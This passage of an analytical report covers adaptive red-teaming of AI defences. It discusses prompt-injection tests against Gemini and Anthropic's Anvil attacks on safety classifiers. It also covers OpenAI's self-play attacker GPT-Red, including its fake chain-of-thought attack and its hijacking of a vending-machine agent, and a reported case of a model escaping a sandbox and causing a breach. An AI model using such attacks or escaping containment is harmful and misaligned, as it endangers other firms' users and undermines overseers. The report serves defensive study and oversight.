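| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the model's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

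Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's was 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and the Data Sentinel paper reported that the defence missed almost no injections. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching also looked strong when Nasr and colleagues replayed AgentDojo's own attacks against them, with attack success rates as low as 1%.

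We can't use the table to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one on its original tasks and varied the attacker. PIGuard's 71% might reflect a better filter or a less suitable attack. They also gave the search attacker the filters' confidence scores, which real attackers often can't see, and set no tight limit on computing power. They defend this as standard practice in security, where testers assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources. The MELON result suggests that inside knowledge helps but isn't essential, since the attacker succeeded 76% of the time without it. The targets included Model Armor, a Google product that was guarding Gemini 2.5 Pro in this test, so they weren't all small research models.

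The rows most relevant to closed loops are the defences that involve training. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign were all trained on attacks that their developers had generated, and a new attacker beat all three almost every time. Nasr and colleagues compare this to the history of image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of weak or precomputed attacks also failed. Optimising new attacks against the classifier throughout its training did help, which is a strong argument for closing the loop. They add that the protection covered the kinds of attack used in training.

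Data Sentinel is the closest of the twelve to a closed loop, because its detector was trained with a minimax objective, in which an attacker tries to defeat the detector while the detector learns to resist. The new attacker found text that redefined the model's task, so that doing the attacker's task looked like doing the user's. The detector had learned to flag text that pulled the model away from its instructions, and this text didn't appear to do that. The failure fits the pattern from Go, where the defender had learned to stop its training opponent and little else, though one failure doesn't show that adversarial training can't work for language models.

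People did better than the algorithms. On the scenarios that both attempted, the search attacker succeeded in 69% and the human participants in 100%. The human figure counts a scenario as solved if any one of several hundred people solved it, but a public product also faces many attackers, any one of whom might succeed.

### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

Developers can run adaptive tests on their own models before anybody else does. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes automated attackers that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The attackers optimise their text for the version they are attacking, so a new model isn't tested only on attacks developed against earlier ones.

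The main scenario is much like the one with the email assistant. An attacker's email tries to make Gemini call a tool that sends the user's private information out. The attacker doesn't know what the private information is or exactly what the user asked, so it needs a text that works in many situations. The ideal text x maximises

average over d and u of A(M(u, d, x), d)

where d is the private data, u is the user's request, M is the model's output, and A is 1 if the output contains a tool call that would leak the data and 0 otherwise. The attacker can't compute this average, since real users' data is unknown to it. It therefore optimises the text on invented conversations with invented secrets, and the testers then measure the success rate on conversations it hasn't seen.

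This design avoids some of the problems with judges described in earlier sections. Whether a tool call contains a particular secret in the right format is a matter of fact, while people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

Shi and colleagues found that many defences that did well on static tests failed against subtle changes to the attack. They also found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, because they also followed the attacker's instructions better. A weak model may resist an injection only because it can't carry out what the attacker wants, so a low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a defence is working.

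Google used its findings to train Gemini 2.5 on attacks. Shi and colleagues report that this kind of training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably worsening its other work, contrary to a common view in the academic literature. They don't think the training is enough on its own, because nobody can list every possible attack, and they recommend defences at each layer of the system around the model. They tested the model without the extra safeguards in Google's products, so the attacks' success rates would differ in practice.

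The Gemini tests support the same conclusion as those by Nasr and colleagues, but the two sets of tests are not independent, because seven people worked on both. One of them, Chawin Sitawarin, later worked on Anthropic's automated attacker.

### Anvil

In November 2026, Anthropic announced Anvil, an automated red team built on its own Claude models. According to 智东西, Anvil starts many independent Claude sessions that attack a target in parallel and adapt their requests to its replies. Researchers can suggest starting strategies. The targets are Claude models with classifiers around them, which are filters that try to detect and block dangerous exchanges. The tests covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and leaks of hidden reasoning, which a model writes before its answer and Anthropic does not show to users.

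Anthropic's previous automated attacker could also rewind a conversation, but it had no tools for probing the classifiers' scores or exploring complicated strategies. With a similar budget, it completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anvil completed 118. A replayed attack can't search for the boundary between what the classifier blocks and what it allows, but more than 84% of Anvil's sessions included at least five consecutive attempts to find it.

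Anvil supplies the attacks, and Anthropic's researchers use its findings to compare and improve classifiers, so people still make decisions between rounds. Anvil is valuable here because Anthropic measured one series of improvements, to the classifiers that guard hidden reasoning, in three different ways.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Static: share of replayed attacks that the classifiers missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
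| Adaptive: requests before half of Anvil's sessions got a substantial leak, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Adaptive: the same measure, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Real traffic: success rate of attempts to extract reasoning, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Real traffic: the same measure, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

All three measures improved, but by very different amounts. Misses on the static test fell by a factor of almost 80, while Anvil needed only 3.4 times as many requests on Opus 5.5 and 3 times as many on Fable 5.1. Anvil still got substantial leaks in half its sessions, but an overseer who saw only the first row could reasonably think that Anthropic had almost eliminated leaks.

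The traffic figures are the best evidence that the classifiers improved against attackers other than Anvil, since real users took no part in developing the classifiers. Anthropic says it made other improvements to its protections over the same period, so it doesn't attribute the whole fall in real attacks to Anvil. It reports only that the fall coincided with the gains in Anvil's tests.

A low rate in real traffic can also mean that few skilled people tried, and some may already have moved to an easier model. On Fable 5.1, the only model with both an adaptive and a traffic figure, extraction fell to zero in traffic even though Anvil could still do it. This difference matters if a more determined attacker appears. Traffic figures also omit attempts that the developer doesn't recognise.

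Even the adaptive figures may overstate how well the classifiers resist attack. To save time, Anthropic built a library of 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. This cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still ranked the classifier versions in the same order. But an attacker that starts from known strategies mainly tests whether those strategies have become harder to use. An attacker that started from a different strategy might need far fewer than 9,003 requests.

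### Anvil and human testers

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of building a jailbreak-finding method that matched or exceeded the combined ability of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for weaknesses they report. The goal covered only classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic recorded it as complete on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September.

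The comparison used eight test questions on each of three generations of classifier, for a total of 24 settings. 智东西 reports that Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the human testers in 23 settings and tied in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours to find jailbreaks that drew out significantly harmful information, which people often failed to do in weeks. It also found three universal jailbreaks, templates that work on several questions with small changes, and these scored higher than the two best that people submitted.

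Long human tests that find nothing are therefore weaker evidence than they look. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes over 1,700 hours of red teaming against an Anthropic filter, during which no attack got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. The result also depends on who is testing. When Anthropic opened an earlier system to the public, 339 people took part and one team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. These tests used different classifiers and scoring rules from Anvil's, so they don't show that Anvil would have beaten the *Constitutional Classifiers++* filter.

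In cybersecurity, the result depends on what counts as a success. Outside experts attempted 22 combinations of task and model and reported 11 successes. Anthropic accepted only two, because its stricter rule requires the protected model to do every step. In the other nine, the experts had used other models, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the code. Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations it tried, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to reach the first success in each. The strict rule is sensible for measuring how well the safeguards work, but the experts' 11 successes are also relevant because a criminal would be willing to use a second model.

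In the third comparison, on leaks of hidden reasoning, Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. A first success depends partly on luck, so Anvil's success rate across tasks is more reliable evidence. Within about 102,200 requests, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The worst leaks on each side were about equally severe, so Anvil's advantage was speed and coverage.

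Some of Anvil's lead may come from better access. It could probe the classifiers' scores, which would give it an advantage over any human tester who saw only whether a request went through.

People still found attacks that Anvil missed. Anthropic sampled attacks from the human and automated records, and Claude sorted them into 54 groups by strategy.

| Who found the strategy | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
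| Both | 30 | Anvil had the higher average score in 21 |
| People only | 18 | Median score 0.38 |
| Anvil only | 6 | Median score 0.65 |

People therefore covered 48 of the 54 groups and Anvil 36. Anvil carried out most of the shared strategies better, but a defender trained only on its attacks would have no examples from a third of the groups. The previous section described how this kind of gap leads to overfitting to the training opponent. The 18 strategies that only people found were weaker on average, though this may partly be because people carried them out. Given its results on the shared strategies, Anvil might carry out these 18 more effectively if researchers suggested them as starting points.

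These counts are approximate. They come from samples, so a strategy that seems missing from one side may have appeared in records that nobody sorted. Claude also classified the attacks, which came from a system built on Claude, and another judge might have grouped them differently.

A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that people outperformed their search attacker. Anvil's results suggest that people have largely lost their advantage in finding severe jailbreaks, at least in the areas Anthropic tested. Their advantage in finding a variety of jailbreaks has lasted longer.

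### What an overseer should ask for

The most informative single measure is an adaptive test of the exact version that the developer plans to release, run by a new attacker, with the success rate given at several budgets. One budget isn't enough. Suppose that an attacker has an even chance of success after 1,000 requests, and a classifier update raises this to 3,000. If each request is equally likely to succeed, the attacker's chances change as follows:

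| Requests the attacker can send | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 90% |

A developer could present the same update as cutting successful attacks by two thirds or as making almost no difference. Real attackers learn from earlier attempts, so a larger budget would raise their chances of success faster than it would for attackers who don't learn.

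The overseer should also know how much access the attacker had. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company gave two government testing bodies live classifier scores, details of the safeguards and a record of known vulnerabilities. This let the testers concentrate on likely weaknesses. An attacker's failure to find anything is much weaker evidence that the safeguards work if the attacker had no such help.

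A success rate also needs a stated threshold for harm, because jailbreaks range from unlocking a minor misbehaviour to unlocking a wide range of dangerous help. When Anthropic proposed a severity framework for Fable 5, it noted that the field had not agreed on one. Without a threshold, readers can easily misunderstand an accurate statement. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, yet Anvil extracted hidden reasoning from the same model. Both can be true because a substantial leak of reasoning need not be critical. Anthropic also acknowledges in the system card that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless requests as a precaution, and an overseer should ask how many.

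The static test is still the least resource-intensive way to check whether a defender can still handle old attacks. Real traffic can reveal attackers that nobody thought to simulate, but only after release, when a failure may already have hurt someone. Neither should replace the adaptive test in deciding whether to release the defender.

### Whether raising the attacker's costs is enough

Many practitioners would say that a defence succeeds if it triples an attacker's costs. Shi and colleagues argue that formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings, so most security improvements work by making attacks harder and more expensive. Locks and passwords are useful for the same reason. Extra requests also take time and give the developer more chances to notice the attacker and close the account.

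Anthropic's safeguards increased the number of messages Anvil needed for most cybersecurity tasks from between 100 and 1,000 to between 1,000 and 10,000, with a maximum increase of 28 times. An outsider would also need a strong model that is willing to attack. When Anthropic switched on the safeguards of the model that Anvil uses as its attacker, they blocked 97% of the sessions, 85% of them at the first request.

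Nasr and colleagues set a higher standard. They accept a defence as secure if breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with encryption, but not if it would take a cluster of GPUs running for a day. This is too strict for some attacks. A person who wants help with a petty fraud is unlikely to send thousands of requests, so a defence that can only be broken that way is adequate against them.

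The argument from cost is much weaker when an attacker can reuse a successful attack. If finding a prompt injection takes 3,000 requests at a cent each, the attacker pays $30. Sending it to 10,000 inboxes brings the cost down to 0.3 cents per victim, and tripling that cost would barely matter. This is why Shi and colleagues concentrate on attacks that work across many users. Cost is also a poor protection where a single success could be catastrophic, as with biological weapons, because the attackers who matter most are willing to pay.

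Attacks can also become cheaper without any change to the defence. The classifier updates made Anvil's attacks about three times as expensive, but replacing human experts with Anvil had cut the number of requests to a first leak by a factor of 235. Even if luck exaggerated that figure tenfold, the change of attacker would have had a larger effect than the classifier updates. 智东西 also reports that Anvil generally succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model. A developer who relies on cost therefore has to decide in advance how much an attack should cost, given the harm it could do, and measure the cost again whenever a stronger attacker becomes available.

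## Capability ratcheting

Capability ratcheting is the unplanned growth of attack skill from round to round in a closed loop. The name comes from the ratchet, a tool that turns only one way, and the worry is that attack skill will also grow without slipping back, even when the developer just wanted a safer defender. When the loop ends, the developer releases the defender but still has the attacker.

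An attacker can also get stronger for reasons unrelated to the loop. Developers usually build attackers on general-purpose models, so a better general model tends to make a better attacker. Anvil, for example, generally succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model. Slowing the loop would not prevent this. A developer may also openly decide to build a strong attacker. *GPT-6 Cyber*, a November 2026 announcement from OpenAI, presents a model that the company trained to find exploitable software flaws and is offering to trusted defenders. Unlike skill that builds up as a by-product, this skill had the approval of someone who can answer for it.

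An overseer can separate what the loop added from what the base model brought with it:

training gain = success rate of the trained attacker − success rate of the model it started from

To separate the effect of attack training from that of a better base model, an overseer has to test the models with the same tools, the same number of attempts and the same frozen defender. Suppose that without attack training, last year's model succeeds 20% of the time and this year's succeeds 35% of the time, and that this year's model reaches 60% after training in the loop. The better base model then accounts for 15 of the 40 extra points and the loop for 25. To learn whether anybody decided on those 25 points, the overseer also needs to know what the developer planned before the run.

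GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, falls between ratcheting and a deliberate decision. OpenAI set out to build a strong attacker and chose how much computing power to devote to it, but nobody specified which attacks it would discover.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Earlier automated attackers often repeated known strategies or, as OpenAI noted in its previous research on the subject, produced new ones that didn't work. Wallace and colleagues tried to get past this by letting the attacker experiment before it commits to an attack, on a wide range of tasks and against many defenders. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Each step of its training runs as follows:

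1. The training system picks a task, such as researching a question on the web, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where GPT-Red may write and a goal for the attack, such as getting the defender to send out simulated private data.
3. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, revises them and submits one.
4. Code and language-model checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and a rejected attack earns nothing.
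5. The defender carries on with its task with the attack in place, and reinforcement learning updates both models according to the result.

For prompt injections, GPT-Red earns a reward for achieving the malicious goal within the rules. The defender earns a reward for ignoring the attack and finishing the original task, so it gains nothing by stopping work. For jailbreaks, a scoring guide measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it. Wallace and colleagues closed two loopholes in the jailbreak tasks by rejecting attacks that already contain the forbidden material and attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

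The rules describe what a realistic attacker could do. GPT-Red may alter a single tool response (such as a search result) or a few unimportant files, but not the user's instruction files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is replacing, and it gets a limited number of trial runs. It sometimes also sees the defender's full record of a trial and the probabilities the defender assigned to each word, which is more than most outsiders would have.

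Most of the tasks are ordinary training tasks with a slot added for the attacker. They include web browsing, email and calendars, coding, and working from screenshots. Reusing these tasks is convenient for the developer, but it is also one way attack skill could spread without anyone separately deciding to extend it, because whenever OpenAI trains its models for a new kind of work, the attacker can practise on that work too.

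The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

The researchers also compared self-play with simpler arrangements in smaller experiments on conflicts between instructions. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen one that wrote attacks from a prompt, a frozen one that could also test its drafts, and one that learned through self-play. The defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it became good at beating its own opponent but did worse against others and was more likely to settle on a few strategies.

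Wallace and colleagues added defenders that were robust in different ways to prevent the collapse they had seen with a single defender. This encouraged the attacker to look for each defender's particular weakness. In one test, the researchers trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then took the attacks that had beaten each defender and tried them on the other eight. Many didn't work, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to its target. Part of the evidence for variety therefore comes from defenders that weren't learning, so it supports using many opponents more directly than it supports training them all at once.

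GPT-5.6, the model OpenAI wanted to protect, took no part in this self-play. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red finished training first and then generated attacks for GPT-5.6's training. OpenAI had used weaker precursors in the same way over the previous six months, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. So the exchange was closed within the self-play run, but people decided when to start a new attacker, which base model to use and when to pass its attacks on to a production model.

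### What GPT-Red could break

The best-known result comes from a re-creation of a 2025 competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents read. GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or their goals.

The loop accounts for only part of the 71-point lead. When Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the same job without any attack training, it did about as well as the people. It did much better when it could test drafts on the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. Only that last improvement comes from training. The human attacks were written in the original contest, so the comparison does not cover everything a skilled person could do with the same access. Wallace and colleagues also warn that people may find kinds of attack that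 GPT-Red does not.

A separate test shows more clearly what training added. GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 tried to get a coding agent to leak data in ten tasks, with the same tools and three runs each. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

GPT-Red also beat a system in everyday use, an AI agent called Vendy that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy, built by Andon Labs, talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise in, then attacked the live agent by posing as someone with authority over it. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses so that new safeguards could be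 tested. The attack is good evidence that GPT-Red's skill works outside the training environment, although most attackers would not have had such a close simulation of their target.

The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* notes that GPT-Red is poor at long exchanges with its target and at hiding instructions in images. OpenAI had trained it less in both.

### How well newer models resist it

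GPT-5.6 Sol, the version of GPT-5.6 in most of the published results, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive as messages in the conversation. Indirect injections, which reach the model through outside material such as emails and web pages, work more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives an average success rate of 3.77% against Sol. The indirect rate matters more for an agent that reads hundreds of documents from strangers.

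Both rates are averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including weak ones. The Next Web reports that, in a selection of its strongest attacks, more than 90% worked against GPT-5 and fewer than 23% against GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues had trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one collection of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, which makes this kind of test harder than one with a random split. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests.

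OpenAI has continued the programme. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, states that Astra's training scales up the GPT-Red approach. It also includes results from Gray Swan, an outside testing company, on 1,810 attacks from its own competitions. These are the attack success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
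| GPT-Red's direct attacks, average per attempt | 0.05% | 0.01% | 5-fold |
| GPT-Red's indirect attacks, average per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18-fold |
| Gray Swan's indirect attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3-fold |

The Gray Swan rates are higher partly because the attacker gets 15 attempts, so the size of the improvement is more informative than the rates themselves. Against indirect attacks, Astra improved 18-fold on the test built around OpenAI's own attacker and about threefold on attacks from other sources. The threefold gain is still a real benefit, but an overseer who saw only the 18-fold gain would overestimate Astra's improvement against outside attacks.

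### The argument in four premises

These results show a defender getting safer. The case for worrying about ratcheting accepts that and looks at what happens to everybody else:

1. A stronger defender selects for a stronger attacker.
2. The attacker's skill lasts, and it works on systems outside the loop.
3. The defence protects fewer systems than the attacker can break.
4. Nobody sets a ceiling on the attacker's skill.

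If all four premises are true, a developer can release a safer model every time and still add to the total risk, because each release leaves behind an attacker that most other systems can't resist. GPT-Red supports some of the premises much better than others.

### Does a stronger defender produce a stronger attacker?

In the smaller self-play experiments, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to block its current strategy and recovered when the attacker found a new one. Crude attempts to override instructions appeared early in training, and more elaborate attacks emerged only later. If the defender had kept falling for the crude attacks, the attacker would have been under little pressure to develop others. One elaborate attack, which Wallace and colleagues call fake chain-of-thought, presents the attacker's text as the defender's own reasoning. An early version of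 GPT-Red discovered this attack, which worked on GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time.

The obvious objection is that a defender can become too strong to learn from, since an attacker that never succeeds gets no signal about which attempts were better. GPT-5.6 and Astra may be approaching that point. Suppose a training method compares 16 independent attempts at the same goal, and learns only if at least one of them works. With the average rates in the table, the share of groups that contain a success would be:

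| Type of attack | Against GPT-5.6 Sol | Against GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Indirect | 46% | 3% |

An attacker training against Astra in this way would waste 97% of its indirect groups, compared with 54% against Sol. This counts against Wallace and colleagues' prediction that more robust models will give the next attacker a better learning signal.

An attacker that rarely succeeds can still get a training signal. It can revise its drafts many times before it submits one, and judge models comment on the failures, so it can learn that one draft came closer than another. Developers can also mix in weaker defenders or invent harder tasks. But if the successes come mostly against weaker defenders, the strongest defender no longer drives the attacker's improvement. The premise that a stronger defender produces a stronger attacker seems right while the two sides are fairly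 well matched, but doubtful once the defender wins nearly every time. An attacker that stops improving also keeps the skill it already has, so losing the signal stops the ratchet without reversing it.

OpenAI's recent publications don't show whether the attackers are still improving. OpenAI tested Astra with its "latest internal red-teaming attackers", some of which it had kept out of the training, so GPT-Red has successors of some kind. But the card's robustness results measure the defender's performance. To detect ratcheting, an outsider would need results for the new attackers and GPT-Red against the same old defender.

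### Does the skill last, and does it transfer?

Attack skill would not build up if the attacker forgot how to beat earlier defenders. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by playing saved attackers against saved defenders. Later attackers did better against nearly all defenders, old and new. This pattern is expected in a mostly transitive game and is strong evidence against forgetting, though it comes from one of the smaller experiments, not from GPT-Red's own run.

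OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 instead of continuing to train a precursor, so any attack skill stored in the precursor's weights did not pass directly to its successor. Diao and colleagues, by contrast, carried the same attacker from round to round. OpenAI's new attackers still benefit indirectly from earlier work, through training environments, hardened defenders to practise on, and engineers who know what worked. Starting fresh gives people a natural point to ask whether they want another attacker and how strong it should be. But it does little to limit skill if every new run is larger than the last and begins from a better model.

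The evidence for transfer is stronger. GPT-Red succeeded in competition scenarios it had not trained on and against the vending-machine agent. When the researchers replayed attacks from its training run on older GPT-5 models, the attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against some of those models. On a much smaller scale, Diao and colleagues had found that an attacker trained only against a small model got better at attacking GPT-4.

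In the experiment with nine defenders, many of the individual attacks worked only on their original target. But an attacker's ability to probe an unfamiliar system and find its weak point can transfer even when the resulting attack doesn't, and OpenAI deliberately trained this ability. It depends on access, so an attacker that learns by querying its target is less dangerous to a system that limits queries or detects a long run of failed attempts.

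### Does the attacker reach further than the defence?

Training hardens only the model that receives it. By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, including production models up to GPT-5.5. Only later models were trained on its attacks. A firm that still runs an older model or uses another company's model gets no benefit from GPT-5.6's training. Wallace and colleagues state that the fake-reasoning attack works reliably against a wide range of models.

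OpenAI responds that it keeps the attacker inside the company. Nobody outside can use the attacker, however many systems it could break in principle, while everyone who uses the hardened model benefits from the defence. The premise therefore matters only to the extent that the attacker, or an equally capable one, might become available outside the company.

A hypothetical example shows how likely that would have to be for the loop to do more harm than good. In this example, 100 firms run AI agents, and each has a 20% chance of being successfully attacked this year, so attackers would hit 20 firms on average. The loop produces a hardened model, and 30 of the firms adopt it.

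| Situation | 30 firms with the hardened model | 70 other firms | Firms hit on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 20% each | 20% each | 20 |
| Loop, attacker stays inside | 1% each | 20% each | 14.3 |
| Loop, attacker gets out | 4% each | 80% each | 57.2 |

The loop prevents 5.7 successful attacks if the attacker doesn't leak and causes 37.2 additional ones if it does. It therefore does more good than harm only if the chance of a leak is below about 13%. Getting the hardened model to more users can help as much as guarding the attacker. If 60 firms adopted the model instead of 30, the loop would prevent 11.4 attacks without a leak or cause 14.4 additional ones with a leak, which would raise the break-even chance of a leak to 44%.

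The first row of the table is the weakest part of this calculation because it assumes that outside attackers won't improve on their own. If criminals will soon have an equally strong attacker anyway, a leak does less harm and the hardened model is more valuable. Researchers who build attackers like GPT-Red are in effect betting that criminals will. The Next Web reports that Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's creators, thinks anyone else would find such an attacker hard to train. If he is right, others are less likely to replicate GPT-Red, but the excuse that somebody else would have built one anyway is also weaker.

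### Does anyone set a ceiling?

People set limits on these loops. OpenAI chose GPT-Red's compute budget, and developers also choose how much compute to use when searching for attacks after training. When it previewed GPT-5.6, OpenAI had run automatic searches for universal jailbreaks for the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a common AI chip. It also planned to keep automated red teaming running throughout the model's deployment.

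People can also stop runs. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that OpenAI paused a pre-release model after it escaped a sandbox (a closed-off test environment) and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. While preparing Astra, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet its new security requirements until the work complied.

Developers could impose a ceiling on an attacker's skill, but a compute budget doesn't do this. It limits only the resources used in training, and the same budget produces more skill with each improvement in the base model or the method. GPT-Red's budget would have been the same whether it broke 30% of the competition's scenarios or 84%. A ceiling on skill would be a rule such as "stop and get approval if the attacker breaks more than half of the outside systems we test it on". Wallace and colleagues describe no such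 rule for GPT-Red, and they plan to keep training stronger attackers with more compute and data.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to measured levels of dangerous capability. Astra reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, which triggered stricter isolation, monitoring of all its tool use, and an alignment test it had to pass before staff could use it. An attacker built on Astra would presumably fall under the same controls. But the Critical level covers finding and exploiting flaws in well-protected software, so an attacker could be extremely good at deceiving AI agents without ever reaching it.

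The task itself provides no stopping point. OpenAI has acknowledged that some attacks on AI browsers are likely to remain possible (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). If the defence will never be finished, there will always be a sensible reason for another round. The developer may approve every round, each with good justification, without anyone deciding that the final attacker should exist. This is the most convincing form of the argument because it requires only that approvals concern the next run's budget and never the attacker's accumulated skill.

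### Keeping the attacker inside

OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from its products to keep the model's malicious skills out of attackers' hands while still training production models to resist those skills. With a single-model design, anyone who received the defender would also receive the attacker. Separation also helps oversight because the developer can lock, log or delete the attacker without changing a product.

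GPT-Red's weights could be stolen. A thief could use a copy immediately, without repeating the training, because the model works on new targets and follows high-level suggestions about strategy. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation, and for Astra-based models it also encrypted saved copies and made access rules stricter. GPT-Red had finished training before these changes and is built on GPT-5.5 rather than Astra, so an overseer should ask separately how OpenAI protects it and its precursors, including saved versions no longer in use.

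Axios reported OpenAI's finding that one of its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the Astra card, the incident centred on difficult problems from a hacking benchmark. Nothing suggests that GPT-Red was involved. But an attacker in training also has tools, a goal and a reward for getting past defences, and the Hugging Face case shows that a model can carry this kind of behaviour outside the exercise. A developer therefore has to guard against the attacker's own actions as well as against theft.

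Encryption also doesn't protect against insiders who are allowed to use the attacker. GPT-Red is meant to be a tool that employees can point at any model, system or goal, so an employee could also point it at a customer. Monitoring at OpenAI covers Astra's behaviour and can alert people who can stop a run. Detecting misuse by staff requires different records, showing who started each attack, what it targeted and who approved it.

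Security can't prevent other groups from imitating GPT-Red. The paper explains the method in some detail, and although GPT-Red's budget is beyond most groups, they could reproduce parts of its advantage for much less. GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's training improved considerably once it could test its drafts, so a capable general model and some ordinary software already provide part of the skill. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that another research group independently discovered the fake-reasoning attack at about the same time. Isolating GPT-Red probably gives OpenAI time, but it's hard to say how much. Public models are improving quickly enough that attack skills requiring a huge training run this year may need only a good prompt in a year or two.

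Keeping the attacker secret also keeps it from other defenders. After the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that safety requires open collaboration and broad access to AI for "every defender, everywhere". Publishing GPT-Red's weights would go too far, since attackers could download them too. With Vendy, OpenAI itself ran the attacker against another company's agent and reported what it found. If it offered this service to more companies, it could protect systems that its own model training doesn't reach, without releasing the weights. Each customer would still learn which attacks work on its own system, and some of those attacks would also work on other companies' systems.

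## Offensive tools that nobody specified

OpenAI can keep GPT-Red's skill to itself because the skill is stored in the model's weights, and nobody can use it without running the model. The fake-reasoning attack that an early version discovered is much harder to contain because it is a way of writing text, and anyone who has seen an example can try it on another system.

An offensive tool is an attack artefact that other people can reuse outside the training loop that produced it. Templates spread most easily, but a developer who sees one can often block it. A program that generates attacks is just as easy to copy and can produce new attacks when the old ones stop working, but it needs computing power. A trained attacker model becomes a tool once someone else can run its weights.

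People can also turn a model's skill into a tool without copying its weights. The network that beat KataGo stored its ring attack in its weights, but an expert player worked out the attack by studying the network's games, and people then used it to beat other Go programs.

### When a discovery becomes an oversight problem

A red team is not much use if it finds only the attacks its developer already had in mind, so the developer can welcome an attack that nobody specified. Suppose the attacker in the email example finds that a message disguised as a calendar correction gets the assistant to leak the customer list. Nobody specified that attack, but the developer is glad to learn of it and trains the assistant to resist it.

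If the same message works on most other firms' assistants, or the attacker has written a program that produces a working message for any assistant, the developer still benefits from the discovery but now holds something that could harm other companies' customers. Somebody has to decide whether to delete it, restrict access to it, warn the other firms or publish it. A discovery becomes an oversight problem when it works outside the training loop and nobody with the authority to decide what to do with it has done so.

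The developer needs to make a second decision once the tool exists, because the person who approved the training run could not know in advance what the attacker would find.

### Hide-and-seek

An OpenAI experiment without language models is the best-known example of self-play producing strategies its designers had not foreseen. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in two teams of one to three. The playing area had fixed walls, plus two ramps and up to nine boxes that the agents could move or lock in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

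After that, the hiders received 1 point at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far from the playing area, but they earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp. The teams still went through six strategies:

| Strategy | Team | Total games before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
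| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building a shelter out of boxes | Hiders | 25 million |
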